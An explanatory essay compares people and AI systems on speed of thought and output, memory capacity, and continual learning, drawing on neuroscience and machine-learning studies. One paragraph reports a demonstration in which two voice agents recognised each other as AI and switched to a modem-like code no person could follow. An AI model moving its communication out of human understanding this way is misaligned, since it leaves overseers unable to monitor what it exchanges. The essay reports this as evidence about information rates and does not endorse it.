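Researchers differ on whether people think much faster than they can express their thoughts. Zheng and Meister consider the feeling that they do an illusion. People could take any one of about a thousand actions in the next second, so they feel as if they could do them all at once, but in practice they do them in sequence. Zheng and Meister predict that even someone with a brain implant would communicate at about 10 bits per second. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, is more cautious. All existing measurements come from people acting through a natural body,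 so they can't rule out a faster internal stream of plans or meanings. Jiang treats the size of any such stream as an open empirical question.

Current brain-computer interfaces are slower than hands, so they don't settle the matter. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people using a mouse averaged about 5 to 6 bits per second, while those using the brain-computer interface stayed below half a bit per second. Zheng and Meister cite a faster device that decodes the handwriting a paralysed person intends to produce, but it reaches only 1.5 bits per second.

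### Does movement count?

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski published an objection to the 10-bit limit. As Xie and Alanwar summarize it, deliberate thought does seem to be this slow, but the unconscious control of movement is faster. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski say this control engages most neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of a person's information throughput. Sauerbrei told The New York Times that counting the signals behind standing, walking and recovering from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He accepted the estimate for conscious tasks, though, and called the argument for it "pretty airtight".

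Meister replied to the general objection about unconscious processing in an interview with Neith in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*. He said that faster unconscious processing is possible in principle, but that he knew of no case in which it had made someone learn or respond much faster than expected. For evidence on reflexes, his survey with Zheng analysed published measurements of how a tethered fly tries to turn when its surroundings rotate. They found that the fly's response carried only 0.62 bits per second, about a hundredth of what a single neuron in its visual system conveys about the same kind of motion. This covers only one dimension of flight, and they concede that a freely moving fly may do better.

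An earlier study of dance suggests how high the human figure could be if all movement were counted. In *Let Us Dance Just a Little Bit More*, Roos, Oulasvirta and colleagues (2011) asked a professional dancer to perform ballet sequences twice while cameras tracked 37 markers on her body 120 times per second. They measured how much one performance revealed about the other. Complex movements that she repeated precisely scored high, while random wobbling scored almost nothing. Their estimates ranged from 640 to 1,653 bits per second.

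These figures are probably too high. The parts of a body move together, and Roos and colleagues removed only simple, linear relationships between them, so they may have counted the same information more than once. But their method also misses some information because it excludes corrections that differ between performances, the kind a person needs to recover from a trip. The study therefore supports the view that skilled movement can carry far more than 10 bits per second, but it can't show how much Sauerbrei's examples would add.

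Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Jiang explains that Zheng and Meister count choices that change the outcome of a task, such as which face of a Rubik's cube to turn next. They don't separately count the precise control needed to position the fingers, steady the grip and correct the movement by touch, because it serves a choice they have already counted. On this view, 10 bits per second is the rate of the slowest and most compressed part of a system that handles much more information.

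A comparison with a robot can easily go wrong here. Suppose a robot arm has seven motors and its controller sets each one to one of 256 values, 50 times per second. Its output is

7 × 8 bits × 50 per second = 2,800 bits/s,

which looks 280 times faster than a person. Now suppose the arm is sorting cups into eight boxes and places one every two seconds. Choosing between eight equally likely boxes takes 3 bits, so by Zheng and Meister's method the robot produces just 1.5 bits per second. A person who sorted one cup per second would produce twice as much, even though the method ignores everything their muscles did along the way.

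If we count the robot's motor commands, we should also count the person's. The dancer's estimated rate of 640 to 1,653 bits per second is not far below the arm's 2,800. This comparison is still biased towards the robot, because the 2,800 figure measures the size of its commands, including any that are redundant or inaccurate. The 10-bit estimate is therefore good evidence that people are slow at deliberate choices, but weak evidence that a robot would process more information in controlling its body.

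### Reading and writing in a language model

Zheng and Meister say that machines operate at much higher rates than people. They point out that when programs play against people in tournaments of StarCraft, a fast strategy game, organizers require the programs to slow down to a rate of actions that people can sustain. They also imagine future roads designed for machines that process information at kilobits per second. The StarCraft rule is evidence that software can act faster than people through the same controls, but the figure for roads is a prediction.

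Because a language model reads in parallel but writes one token at a time, reading and writing need separate speeds. A simple formula for the time it takes to respond is

*T* = *P*/*r* + (*H* + *A*)/*w*,

where *P* is the number of tokens in the prompt, *H* the number in any hidden reasoning and *A* the number in the visible answer. The model reads *r* tokens per second and writes *w*, and *r* is usually much larger than *w*. The formula leaves out delays in the network and time spent waiting for a free machine.

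Both speeds depend on the model and the hardware, but the reading speed a model needs to match a person can be estimated. At 238 words per minute, a person needs about 7 hours to read a book of 100,000 words. If there are 1.3 tokens to a word, the book has 130,000 tokens, and a model would match the person by reading about 5 tokens per second.

A rough calculation suggests that a model can read far faster than that. The 10-billion-parameter model considered earlier needs 20 billion operations per token, so the whole book takes 2.6 × 10¹⁵ operations. A computer that performed 10¹⁵ operations per second, the lower end of Hutter's estimate for the brain, could do this in 2.6 seconds at full capacity. The true time would be longer because no computer is that efficient and the model also has to compare tokens with one another, which takes a lot of computation in a long text. But even if it were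 a hundred times slower, it would finish in under four and a half minutes, nearly a hundred times faster than the person.

The model would still need a context window large enough for the book, and it might overlook things in the middle. A person who reads for seven hours can stop to think or reread a difficult page. The calculation compares reading speed, and a test of comprehension might give a different result.

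Writing the book takes much longer. An expert who typed 120 words per minute without a break would need almost 14 hours to copy it out, and an average typist nearly 33. To match the expert, a model would have to write 2.6 tokens per second. For illustration, suppose it writes 100. It then finishes in 1,300 seconds, or about 22 minutes. By Zheng and Meister's method, its rate is

100 tokens/s ÷ 1.3 tokens/word × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character ≈ 385 bits/s,

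about 38 times the expert typist's. At this conversion rate, a model would need to write 260 tokens per second to reach one kilobit per second.

Each token here carries less than 4 bits. The 17 bits per token cited with Lawrence's argument was an upper limit that assumed the model was equally likely to choose any of 100,000 tokens. Treating every key on a keyboard as equally likely leads to the same kind of overestimate. With the lower value, the same model performs about 5 billion operations per bit of output.

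Even 385 bits per second is too high if some of the text isn't useful. A random choice between equally good wordings is noise, like the force of a keystroke. Mistakes also reduce the rate, and a long answer padded with stock phrases contains less than 1 bit per character because a reader could predict so much of it. The same deductions apply to people. But the typist in the example is copying, while a model writing a book, like a human author, also has to decide what to say. The model's advantage over an author would therefore probably be larger than its advantage over a typist, provided that its book were as good as the author's.

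Text may not show how fast machines can exchange information with each other. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents began a conversation in English, recognized each other as AI systems and switched to a modem-like sound code that no person could follow. They argue that the pace of language suits a human listener, who is limited to a few tens of bits per second, and that machines have no such limit. The demonstration shows that software agents can stop using English when no person needs to understand them, but it doesn't by itself show whether they work better without it.

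### Hidden reasoning and parallel copies

A model that writes quickly can be slow to answer if it first writes long reasoning, which is often hidden from the user. At 100 tokens per second, a 200-token answer takes 2 seconds, but if the model first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the user waits 102 seconds for the complete answer. The answer contains about 154 words, or 770 bits, so the model delivers about 7.5 bits per second, less than the expert typist.

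The model doesn't necessarily think more slowly than a person, who would also need time to answer the same question, perhaps much longer than 102 seconds. The chess player's rate of output was far lower still. But a user can't predict from tokens per second alone how soon an answer will arrive. A model that writes half as fast but needs only a tenth of the reasoning would answer in 24 seconds. If a robot has to wait for such reasoning before it moves, the delay becomes part of its reaction time.

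Running more copies doesn't shorten this wait, because it raises total output but not the speed of each copy. A thousand copies that each write 100 tokens per second together produce about 385,000 bits per second and could write a thousand different books in 22 minutes. A single novel in which each chapter depends on the one before would still take about 22 minutes.

Extra copies can help without making any one copy write faster. They could try different solutions to the same problem, and the user could keep the best one. If some attempts needed less reasoning than others, the user could also stop at the first correct answer, provided there was a quick way to recognize it.

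People can work in parallel too. A thousand expert typists together produce 10,000 bits per second. Comparisons should therefore match one copy of a machine with one person, or all its copies with a human workforce.

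## How much information can people and machines store?

At Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits per second, someone who was awake for 16 hours a day and never forgot anything would remember about 17 billion bits after 80 years. That is about 2 gigabytes, which would fit on a cheap memory card. The connections in a human brain might be able to store tens of thousands of times as much. Estimates of human memory therefore depend on whether researchers measure what people remember or what the brain could hold.

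Early estimates of the brain's storage capacity varied widely. In 1950, Alan Turing suggested that it was between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ bits, and *Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2020) reports that researchers still generally accept those bounds. Turing said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than about 10⁹ bits to pass his test of humanlike conversation. John von Neumann arrived at 10²⁰ bits by counting every impulse in the brain over a lifetime. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) calls that figure almost certainly too high.

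### What people remember

*How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986) estimates a normal adult's memory at about a billion bits, the same figure that Bostrom cites. The estimate is based on behaviour rather than on a count of brain cells.

Merkle describes the experiments behind the estimate. People read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables, and took a test minutes or days later. Many questions were true/false or multiple choice, so even a vague memory could help. Often a second group answered the same questions without seeing the material, which showed how many answers people could guess. Landauer converted the difference between the groups into bits and divided it by the time spent studying. The result was close to 2 bits per second for every kind of material. Over 80 years of 16-hour days, that would come to about 3.4 billion bits if people forgot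 nothing, though Landauer also allowed for forgetting.

One of his methods treats each remembered picture as a random code. Short codes would often coincide, so people would mistake new pictures for old ones. If someone had seen 1,000 pictures and wrongly recognized one new picture in ten, each code would need about

log₂ (1,000 / 0.1) ≈ 13 bits.

Landauer estimated 10 to 14 bits per item. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) report in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* that two later experiments, one with children aged 4 and 6, gave values in the same range. They add that Landauer's work drew a detailed critique, to which he replied.

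Mollica and Piantadosi estimated the size of one part of memory, an English speaker's knowledge of the language. They assumed a vocabulary of 40,000 words and idioms and described each meaning by its position along 300 dimensions, at 1 bit per dimension, which gives 12 million bits. The sounds of the words add 400,000 bits, and grammar adds only about 700. The total is 12.5 million bits, with a plausible range of 0.8 million to 41 million. Learning this much in 18 years would mean retaining about 1,900 bits a day, which takes 16 minutes at Landauer's rate. The two estimates are therefore compatible, with language filling about 1% of memory.

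Merkle thinks the figure of a billion bits is accurate only to within a factor of ten. He also notes that Landauer did not measure skills such as riding a bicycle, which matters for a comparison with robots because they need such skills.

### What synapses could hold

The other approach starts with synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. Experience strengthens some synapses and weakens others. A synapse with *W* distinguishable strengths can hold up to log₂ *W* bits.

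Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated *W* from electron microscope images of the rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories. They looked for places where one axon made two synapses on the same dendrite, the branch of a neuron that receives signals. Both synapses have the same history of signals from the two cells, so experience should have made them equally strong. Any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets their strength.

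The pairs were remarkably similar. The researchers measured the heads of the tiny spines on which the synapses sit, because larger heads go with stronger synapses. Within a pair, the typical variation in volume was only 8.3% of the mean, compared with 39% for synapses that one axon made on different dendrites. Across all the spines, the largest head had 60 times the volume of the smallest. The number of sizes that an ideal observer could tell apart was therefore

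*W* = log 60 / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26,

and log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. The factor 1.015 comes from requiring the observer to be right 69% of the time. With a stricter requirement of 76%, the answer falls only slightly, to 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

This calculation is based on 17 pairs from three rats, plus one unusual cluster of three synapses that the researchers left out of the main comparison. Random pairing would produce a match this close only about once in 5,000 tries, so the similarity is probably real, but human synapses might differ. Other methods give lower values. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* reports 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine across several sets of mammalian data, and 2.7 to 2.8 bits for spine volume in the rat hippocampus. It attributes the difference from Bartol and colleagues' estimate to the method of calculation.

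The number of synapses is even less certain. Textbooks often give 100 trillion for the human brain. Nowinski (2024) reviews published counts in *On human nanoscale synaptome* and considers 30 to 138 billion neurons with 1,000 to 30,000 synapses each. He halves the product because every synapse joins two neurons, which gives a total between 15 trillion and about 2,000 trillion. He also calculates that a complete map of these connections could fill up to 95 petabytes. This figure is the amount of data needed to describe the brain's wiring, not the brain's memory capacity.

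With the textbook count and Bartol and colleagues' value, the total is

100 trillion × 4.7 bits = 470 trillion bits,

or 470,000 times Landauer's estimate.

### Why the human estimates differ so much

People need synapses to see, move and keep their bodies running, as well as to remember facts. Merkle points out that the brain is also highly redundant, so many synapses may add nothing to its memory. A person storing 2 bits per second without sleeping would need more than seven million years to fill 470 trillion bits.

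The brain also may not be able to use all the strengths a synapse can have. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* analyses a mathematical model in which each synapse has a limited number of strengths and old memories fade as new ones arrive. In a network with few synapses, extra strengths hardly increase the information stored. They help in a large network, but the information per synapse falls as the network grows. The analysis covered only up to about 8 strengths, so applying it to 26 is an extrapolation. Reading a strength accurately is also slow, because synapses often fail to respond to a signal. Bartol and colleagues conclude that the precision they found requires averaging over several minutes of activity.

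The brain may store information in its pattern of connections as well as in their strengths. Knoblauch, Körner and colleagues (2014), in *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia*, simulated networks that could grow and remove synapses, and these stored much more per synapse than networks that could only change synapse strengths. In a small example, 21 of 49 synapses did nothing, so the other 28 could hold the same memories on their own. Multiplying the number of synapses by the bits per synapse could therefore overestimate or underestimate what a network stores, depending on how it uses its synapses.

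Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because their brains have much more hardware than the facts require. If he was right, a robot that filled nearly all of its memory with facts might store more facts than a person but be worse at finding the relevant ones.

### Files and context windows

A robot can exceed all these human estimates with stored files alone. A one-terabyte disk holds 8 trillion bits, 8,000 times Landauer's figure, and 59 such disks hold more than 470 trillion. Trazzi and Yampolskiy thought that permanent access to an offline copy of Wikipedia could be enough to make an AI qualitatively superintelligent. This seems too generous, because people have had such access for years. Since people can use disks too, disk capacity is little evidence of whose own memory is larger.

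A context window holds much less information. English text contains a little under 4 bits per token, so a window filled with a million tokens of English would contain about 4 million bits. That is a third of Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate for a person's knowledge of English.

### Measuring what parameters hold

Researchers measure how much information a neural network can store by training it on information of known size and testing how much it has retained. They can't use the network's file size because, although each parameter usually takes up 16 or 32 bits on a disk, many different settings of the parameters produce the same behaviour.

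Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li did this with made-up biographies. A program invents people, gives each one random attributes and describes these in sentences. Because the attributes are random, the model has to memorize them. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which uses the same kind of test, counts about 47.6 bits per person, excluding the name, and gives partial credit for incomplete memories. The attributes of a million people therefore contain about 47.6 million bits.

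Allen-Zhu and Li found that models could store about 2 bits per parameter, so the million biographies would need about 24 million parameters. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), models reached 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, but only 1 bit when each appeared 100 times.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's memory by how well it compresses the random strings of tokens it was trained on, which contain no grammar or other pattern. Suppose each token comes from a list of 1,024, so recording one takes 10 bits. If the trained model gives the correct token a probability of one half, a person who has the model needs only 1 more bit to identify it, so the model has memorized the other 9. The researchers added up these savings and repeated the experiment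 with more data until the total stopped rising. They estimate that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter.

Morris and colleagues found that doubling the precision of parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. A 16-bit parameter can take up to 65,536 values, so counting the possible values greatly overstates how much the network can remember. Counting the 26 possible strengths of a synapse may also overstate how much the brain can remember.

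A third experiment found a much lower value: capacity grew by about 0.785 bits for each added parameter. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small two-layer models to memorize randomly assigned answers to short arithmetic-like questions.

The gap between 0.8 and 3.6 has no single proven cause, but several differences between the experiments could explain it. Song and Ye counted only the answer to each question, although their models also had to distinguish the questions, whereas a token in a random string can be both something to remember and a clue to what follows. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also had to process sentences and names, which probably used some of their parameters. The network designs and training methods differed too.

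The amount of training matters because a network takes much longer to memorize new data as it approaches its limit. If the data would fill a fraction *f* of the network's capacity, Song and Ye found that the number of passes through the data needed to memorize it was about

12.07 × *e*^(11.11*f*).

Filling a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 passes through the data, and filling half takes about 3,100. Few facts on the internet appear thousands of times, so an ordinary language model probably stores rare facts at well below the capacity these experiments measure.

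Real models are also trained on far more text than they could memorize. Morris and colleagues mention a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on text memorize specific examples until their capacity is full, then begin to replace these with general patterns. One pattern can take the place of many examples, since a model that has learned to add doesn't need to store a table of sums.

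### Comparing models with people

If each parameter holds 2 to 3.6 bits, a model with a trillion parameters can store 2 to 3.6 trillion bits. That is 2,000 to 3,600 times Landauer's estimate of a billion bits, but about 0.4% to 0.8% of 470 trillion bits.

| Store | Bits |
|---|---|
| Context window of a million tokens, filled with English | about 4 million |
| Knowledge of English (Mollica and Piantadosi) | 12.5 million |
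| What an adult remembers (Landauer) | about 1 billion |
| Model with 10 billion parameters, at 2 to 3.6 bits each | 20–36 billion |
| Model with a trillion parameters, at 2 to 3.6 bits each | 2–3.6 trillion |
| One-terabyte disk | 8 trillion |
| 100 trillion synapses, at the 4.7 bits of Bartol and colleagues | 470 trillion |

The comparison with Landauer suggests that large models have room for far more factual knowledge than a person retains. This holds even if the figures are far off. If people remembered ten times as much as Landauer estimated and parameters held only Song and Ye's 0.785 bits each, the trillion-parameter model would still have 78 times a person's capacity. The model also needs parameters for grammar, reasoning and other skills, but at 2 bits per parameter it could match Landauer's figure with less than a thousandth of them. At that rate, 500 million parameters would hold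 a billion bits, so even a model small enough to run on a robot's own computer could have enough room.

This comparison somewhat favors the model, because its figure is a maximum under intensive training, while Landauer measured what people kept after brief study. The comparison with synapses favors the brain, since it sets the information researchers have recovered from parameters against the number of states synapses can take. Counting possible states for both gives the model 16 bits per parameter, or 16 trillion bits in total, and narrows the gap to a factor of about 29.

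The gap also depends heavily on the number of synapses. With Nowinski's lowest count and 1.9 bits per synapse, the brain would hold 28.5 trillion bits, only 8 to 14 times as much as the model. With his highest count and 4.7 bits, it would hold thousands of times as much as the model. In every case the brain has more room, which is evidence that current models haven't yet exceeded its storage capacity. But it doesn't mean people can recall more than a model can. Much of the brain's extra room may serve perception and movement, and a robot might need a larger network to perceive and move as well as a person does.

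### How many facts models recall

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (April 2026), Bojie Li tried to measure knowledge in models whose developers don't disclose their size. His idea is that reasoning can't replace a stored fact if nothing else implies it. A founding year, for instance, might be any of about 500 plausible years, so specifying it takes about 9 bits. The model must store those bits in its parameters, because even a better algorithm can't work out the year from general principles.

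Li put together 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, with 200 at each level. Most of the easier ones came from GPT-5. For the harder ones, he drew 557 from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and 345 from records of computer science researchers. A question about a researcher asks for the person's field and one piece of evidence, such as the title of a paper, so that a model can't succeed by guessing a common field. Li excluded questions whose answers a model could calculate, and used 1,311 in the final test.

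He then calibrated the test on 93 models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The share of correct answers rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters (*R*² = 0.91). Each equal gain in accuracy therefore requires multiplying the number of parameters by roughly the same factor. This makes sense if most facts are rare, because each increase in size lets a model learn facts that appear less often in its training text. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably identify researchers whose work had only 10 to 50 citations.

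Li also checked whether newer models know more facts for their size. Under what some researchers call the "Densing Law", capability per parameter on tests of reasoning and general ability doubles about every three and a half months. If that applied to facts, accuracy on Li's test should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year among models of the same size. Across 100 dated models, he found a rise of only 1.6 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 4, so a small improvement is possible but not clear. A robot with a small model on board would probably know fewer obscure facts than a large model in a data centre, even if the small model were newer.

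The study is a preprint by a single author, and its estimates are imprecise. When Li used the calibration to estimate a model's size from its score, the 90% prediction interval ran from about a third of the estimate to three times it. To eliminate ambiguous questions, he also removed those that a stronger reference model got wrong but a weaker one got right, which may have made the link between size and knowledge look tighter than it is. The finding of no upward trend is less vulnerable to this problem because it comes from comparing models of different ages after allowing for size.

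### Why stored information may not come out

A model can fail to produce a fact it has stored, or make up a false one where it has stored nothing. GPT-5 lost marks for making up facts in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues. Li gives an example involving a hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o could confirm that the contest existed, but it made up the names of the challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 titles that Li could verify. GPT-4o had apparently stored the contest's existence but not its details.

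Li's main score counts both invented answers and admissions of ignorance as not correct, so two models could get the same score even if one made up far more answers than the other. This matters in a robot, which might act on a false answer but could ask for help if it detected that it had no answer. Li also found that closely related models often give the same wrong answer about a rare fact, so asking a second copy of a model is a poor way to check the first.

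Models don't reveal some of the facts they store because developers train them to decline certain questions. Li estimates that these refusals can lower a model's score by tens of percentage points. He also cites research in which well-known facts crowded out obscure ones, making false answers more likely.

Tests can also overestimate how much a model has memorized. Morris and colleagues warn that a model may produce a sentence it never memorized, either because it worked out the content or because the prompt steered it there. The format of a test also affects estimates for people. Landauer's estimate includes memories that people can retrieve only with a list of options, while Li's questions require an answer from scratch. People would probably appear to know less than a billion bits on a test like Li's.

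A model can avoid some of these failures by looking facts up. Li cites a 2023 study in which models were unreliable on less popular facts when they relied on their parameters, but succeeded when they could retrieve the relevant text. But the retrieved text has to go into the context window, where a model can also lose track of it.

*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) measured how many associations small models could keep in context before they recalled only half of them. For OPT-1.3B, which has 1.3 billion parameters, the limit was about 38. Across 11 models, the limit grew with the number of parameters raised to the power 0.82, so a model with ten times as many parameters could handle about 6.6 times as many associations. This estimate is uncertain enough that the limit could grow in direct proportion to size, and results from such small models are weak evidence about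 the largest current ones. But 38 associations take up only a tiny part of a long document, so a model's context window can hold far more text than the model can use accurately.

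## What does autonomous learning add, and do machines have it?

A robot that couldn't learn by itself might start work with more facts than any person but never add to them. This would hardly matter if we only counted facts, since even a model with 10 billion parameters can probably store more of them than a person retains in a lifetime.

But the robot would lack the facts its own work depends on. In a workshop, it needs to know where people left the tools, what the new employee is called and how hard to pull the door that sticks. Its makers can't supply these facts, because most of them didn't exist when training ended. Its general knowledge would also go out of date. AI companies do refresh their main models, using roughly a trillion tokens each time according to *TFGN* (2026), a proposal for teaching language models new subjects without damaging old ones. However, people choose that data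 and run the training, and the data doesn't describe the robot's particular workshop. The robot would also keep making the same mistakes, even with a faster processor.

### Three places to keep something new

The parameters of today's models stay fixed after training unless something updates them with new information, but a deployed system can still store new information in its context window or in external files.

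The context window needs no training and works at once, but a robot fills it very quickly. Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, used a vision-language-action model that divides each camera image into a grid of 16 × 16 tokens. With three cameras and 30 frames per second, a robot that kept everything it saw would collect

3 × 256 × 30 ≈ 23,000 tokens per second,

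so a window of a million tokens would be full in about 43 seconds. Keeping fewer frames would stretch this to minutes or hours, but the robot would have to guess which moments were going to matter. *TFGN* also rejects long context windows as a substitute for continual learning.

External files last longer and cost almost nothing to store. Genewein and colleagues observe that some people already call this use of files continual learning, since a saved note can spare the same system or another one from repeating the work. Notes suit facts better than skills. A note can record that a robot should grip a plug more firmly, but it can't easily describe the hundreds of small corrections that get the plug into the socket.

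Notes don't reliably help software agents either. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests agents whose parameters are frozen, with and without notes on lessons from earlier work. On one task, the model Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in one of four attempts without the notes and three of four with them. On another, it succeeded once without them and never with them, and on many tasks it failed every time in both conditions. With only four attempts per task, differences this small could be due to chance.

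Of these methods, only changing the parameters can build new knowledge into the network itself, where the model can use it without a search. It can also store skills. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) strictly tests whether this works by training a model on 20 facts, one after another. After each fact, the researchers check whether the model can still use all the earlier ones without being shown them, so the answers must come from the parameters. For comparison, they put the relevant fact in the original model's prompt.

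*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a model's parameters is the loss of certification, rather than the computation required. After a company releases a model, people test it, review its safety and build other software around it. They do all of this with one exact set of parameters, so the results may no longer apply once the parameters change. This matters even more for robots, which can injure people. A robot that retrained itself overnight would differ somewhat from the machine that passed inspection. *In-Cell Learning* proposes updates that leave the released file unchanged, though one of the eight steps in its argument is still open.

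### Catastrophic forgetting

Training a network on new tasks can also make it lose what it learned before. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, defines this effect, known as catastrophic forgetting, as a sharp decline in performance on earlier tasks. The problem has been open since the late 1980s.

A network with two parameters, *a* and *b*, is enough to show how it happens. The network takes two numbers, *x* and *y*, and outputs *ax* + *by*.

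1. At first, *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. The network has learned that the input (1, 1) should give 2, and it does.
2. Engineers now train it on a new fact: the input (1, 0) should give 3. The network gives 1, which is too low.
3. Training adjusts each parameter according to how much it affected the output. Because *y* is 0, *b* had no effect, so only *a* changes. It rises to 3.
4. The network now gets the new fact right. But for the old input (1, 1), it gives 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

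The network had room for both facts, since *a* = 3 and *b* = −1 would get both right. Training didn't reach these values because nothing in the new data showed that the old answer was getting worse. Large networks have the same problem because each parameter contributes to many tasks. A robot could therefore have plenty of unused storage and still lose old knowledge whenever it learned something new.

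*TFGN* describes language models that, after a phase of training on Chinese, answered ordinary prose prompts with Chinese characters. After a phase of training on JavaScript, a programming language, they put pieces of code into their answers to maths questions. People forget too, but someone who takes up Chinese doesn't start using it to answer questions in English. *CLaaS* (2026), which proposes a system for learning from feedback after release, cites research in which larger language models forgot more. If that holds generally, the models with the most storage may be the hardest to update.

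A common measure of forgetting is backward transfer. If a model learns *T* tasks in order, *aᵢ* is its accuracy on task *i* just after learning it and *bᵢ* is its accuracy on the same task at the end, then

backward transfer = Σ (*bᵢ* − *aᵢ*) / (*T* − 1),

where the sum covers every task except the last. Zero means no forgetting on average, and a negative score means that the model got worse at earlier tasks. The score has to be read together with accuracy on new tasks, because a model that learned nothing at all would also score zero.

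One remedy is rehearsal, which mixes old examples with the new ones. If the two-parameter network trained on both facts in turn, it would gradually settle on *a* = 3 and *b* = −1. But rehearsal requires storing the old examples, and the collection keeps growing. As *CLaaS* explains, some researchers instead have the model generate its own practice material.

Another remedy is to freeze the old parameters and add new ones. The small network could keep *a* and *b* at 1 and gain a third parameter, *c* = 2, which it adds only when answering the new question, so the old answer can't change. But every new skill makes the network bigger, and the system has to determine which additions to switch on.

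In *CRAFT* (2026), Hossen, Siddika and colleagues combine several of these ideas. They leave the model's parameters unchanged and train small adjustments to the signals inside the network. Similar tasks share an adjustment, and a penalty discourages new training from changing how the model already behaves. They report better overall performance and less forgetting than strong methods based on low-rank adaptation, a common way of training a small set of added parameters. Such penalties have a drawback when the world changes. If someone moves the tools, a robot should update its record of where they are, and a method that protected all old knowledge equally would make this harder.

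### How copies pool what they learn

People can pass on what they learn only by explaining or demonstrating it. In the list that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom contrasts this long process of training and mentorship with a billion copies of a program synchronizing their databases. Every copy would then have whatever any of them had learned in the previous hour.

Copying a model is much faster than teaching by speech. A model with 10 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 160 billion bits. Yu and colleagues connected their robots to a data centre with a link that carries 30 billion bits per second. That link could send the whole model in a little over 5 seconds, while a teacher who speaks at 13 bits per second would need about 390 years of continuous speech to convey as many bits. This comparison overstates the advantage, because most of those bits wouldn't be new knowledge. But even if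 only one in a million were new, the teacher would need more than three hours to convey what the link delivers in about 5 seconds.

Genewein and colleagues describe two ways for copies to share what they learn. They can exchange recordings of what they saw and did, which other copies replay as training data. Identical copies can also average their parameter updates. Suppose *N* copies start with the same parameters, and copy *i* works out from its own experience that they should change by *gᵢ*. Each copy then applies the average,

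(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g_N*) / *N*.

If the copies contribute equal amounts of data, this is the same small step a single copy would take after processing all the data.

The copies have to average their parameters often. Suppose one copy of the two-parameter network trains on the old fact while another trains on the new one. If they average after every small step, both arrive at (*a*, *b*) = (3, −1). If each finishes its own training first, one ends with (1, 1) and the other with (3, 1). Their average is (2, 1), which is wrong for both facts.

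Sharing also requires the copies to represent information in the same way. Bostrom points out that two arbitrary digital minds couldn't simply swap memories. Robots with different arms or cameras face a similar obstacle, because a movement that works on one body may fail on another.

Genewein and colleagues also warn that recordings of another agent's experience may not provide enough causal information to learn how to act. For example, a person who knows which of two kitchen drawers holds the spoon will always open the correct one, so the recordings show a spoon in whichever drawer the person opens. A robot that learned only from these recordings might conclude that opening a drawer makes a spoon appear in it. When it chose a drawer itself, it would be wrong half the time. A few attempts of its own would correct the mistake.

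The problem is worst when the agent in the recording knew something that the recording leaves out. Recordings from identical robots running the same model are safer, because they can include everything the model used to choose its movements.

### Robots that learn from their own attempts

By late 2026, several groups had shown that robots could improve at physical tasks by practising them. In 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported in *π*0.6* that a vision-language-action model could learn from experience to fold laundry in real homes, assemble boxes and make espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, its training method more than doubled the jobs the robot completed per hour and roughly halved its failure rate. In T-shirt folding, the robots raised their output by about half after two rounds of practice, learning only from their own attempts, with no human corrections.

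In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model on eight tasks at once, using 16 two-armed robots. Four tasks involved restocking groceries. The other four were brewing tea, mixing cocktails, making fruit juice and packing shoes, which each took three to five minutes. In four hours, the fleet gathered about 60 robot-hours of experience. A second network learned to estimate which movements led to success, so the system could learn from failed attempts as well as successful ones.

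The model's average score reached 0.95. On the four long tasks it scored 0.91, compared with 0.68 for a model that had only imitated people and 0.79 for one that had used the new method on older recordings alone. The gain from 0.79 to 0.91 best measures what the new practice added. Judges scored each step separately and gave half marks for steps that needed a second try, so a score of 0.91 doesn't mean that 91% of attempts succeeded.

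Wang and colleagues also took precautions that should limit forgetting. They mixed old recordings with new ones throughout, and during practice they froze the part of the model that interprets images and language. But people took control when a robot needed correcting, so some of the new movements were made by people, not by the robot.

Yu and colleagues removed human corrections from this stage. They first trained models on demonstrations, then had people step in to correct the robots' mistakes. After that, the robots learned from their own attempts as follows:

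1. A robot tries the task, and an operator marks the attempt as a success or a failure.
2. Successful attempts go into a collection that all the robots share.
3. After a failure, the software takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from shortly before the end. It then searches the successful attempts for the moments that look most similar, usually keeping the ten best matches.
4. Training gives extra weight to the movements in and around those moments. The robots never imitate a failed attempt.
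5. The updated model goes back to the whole fleet.

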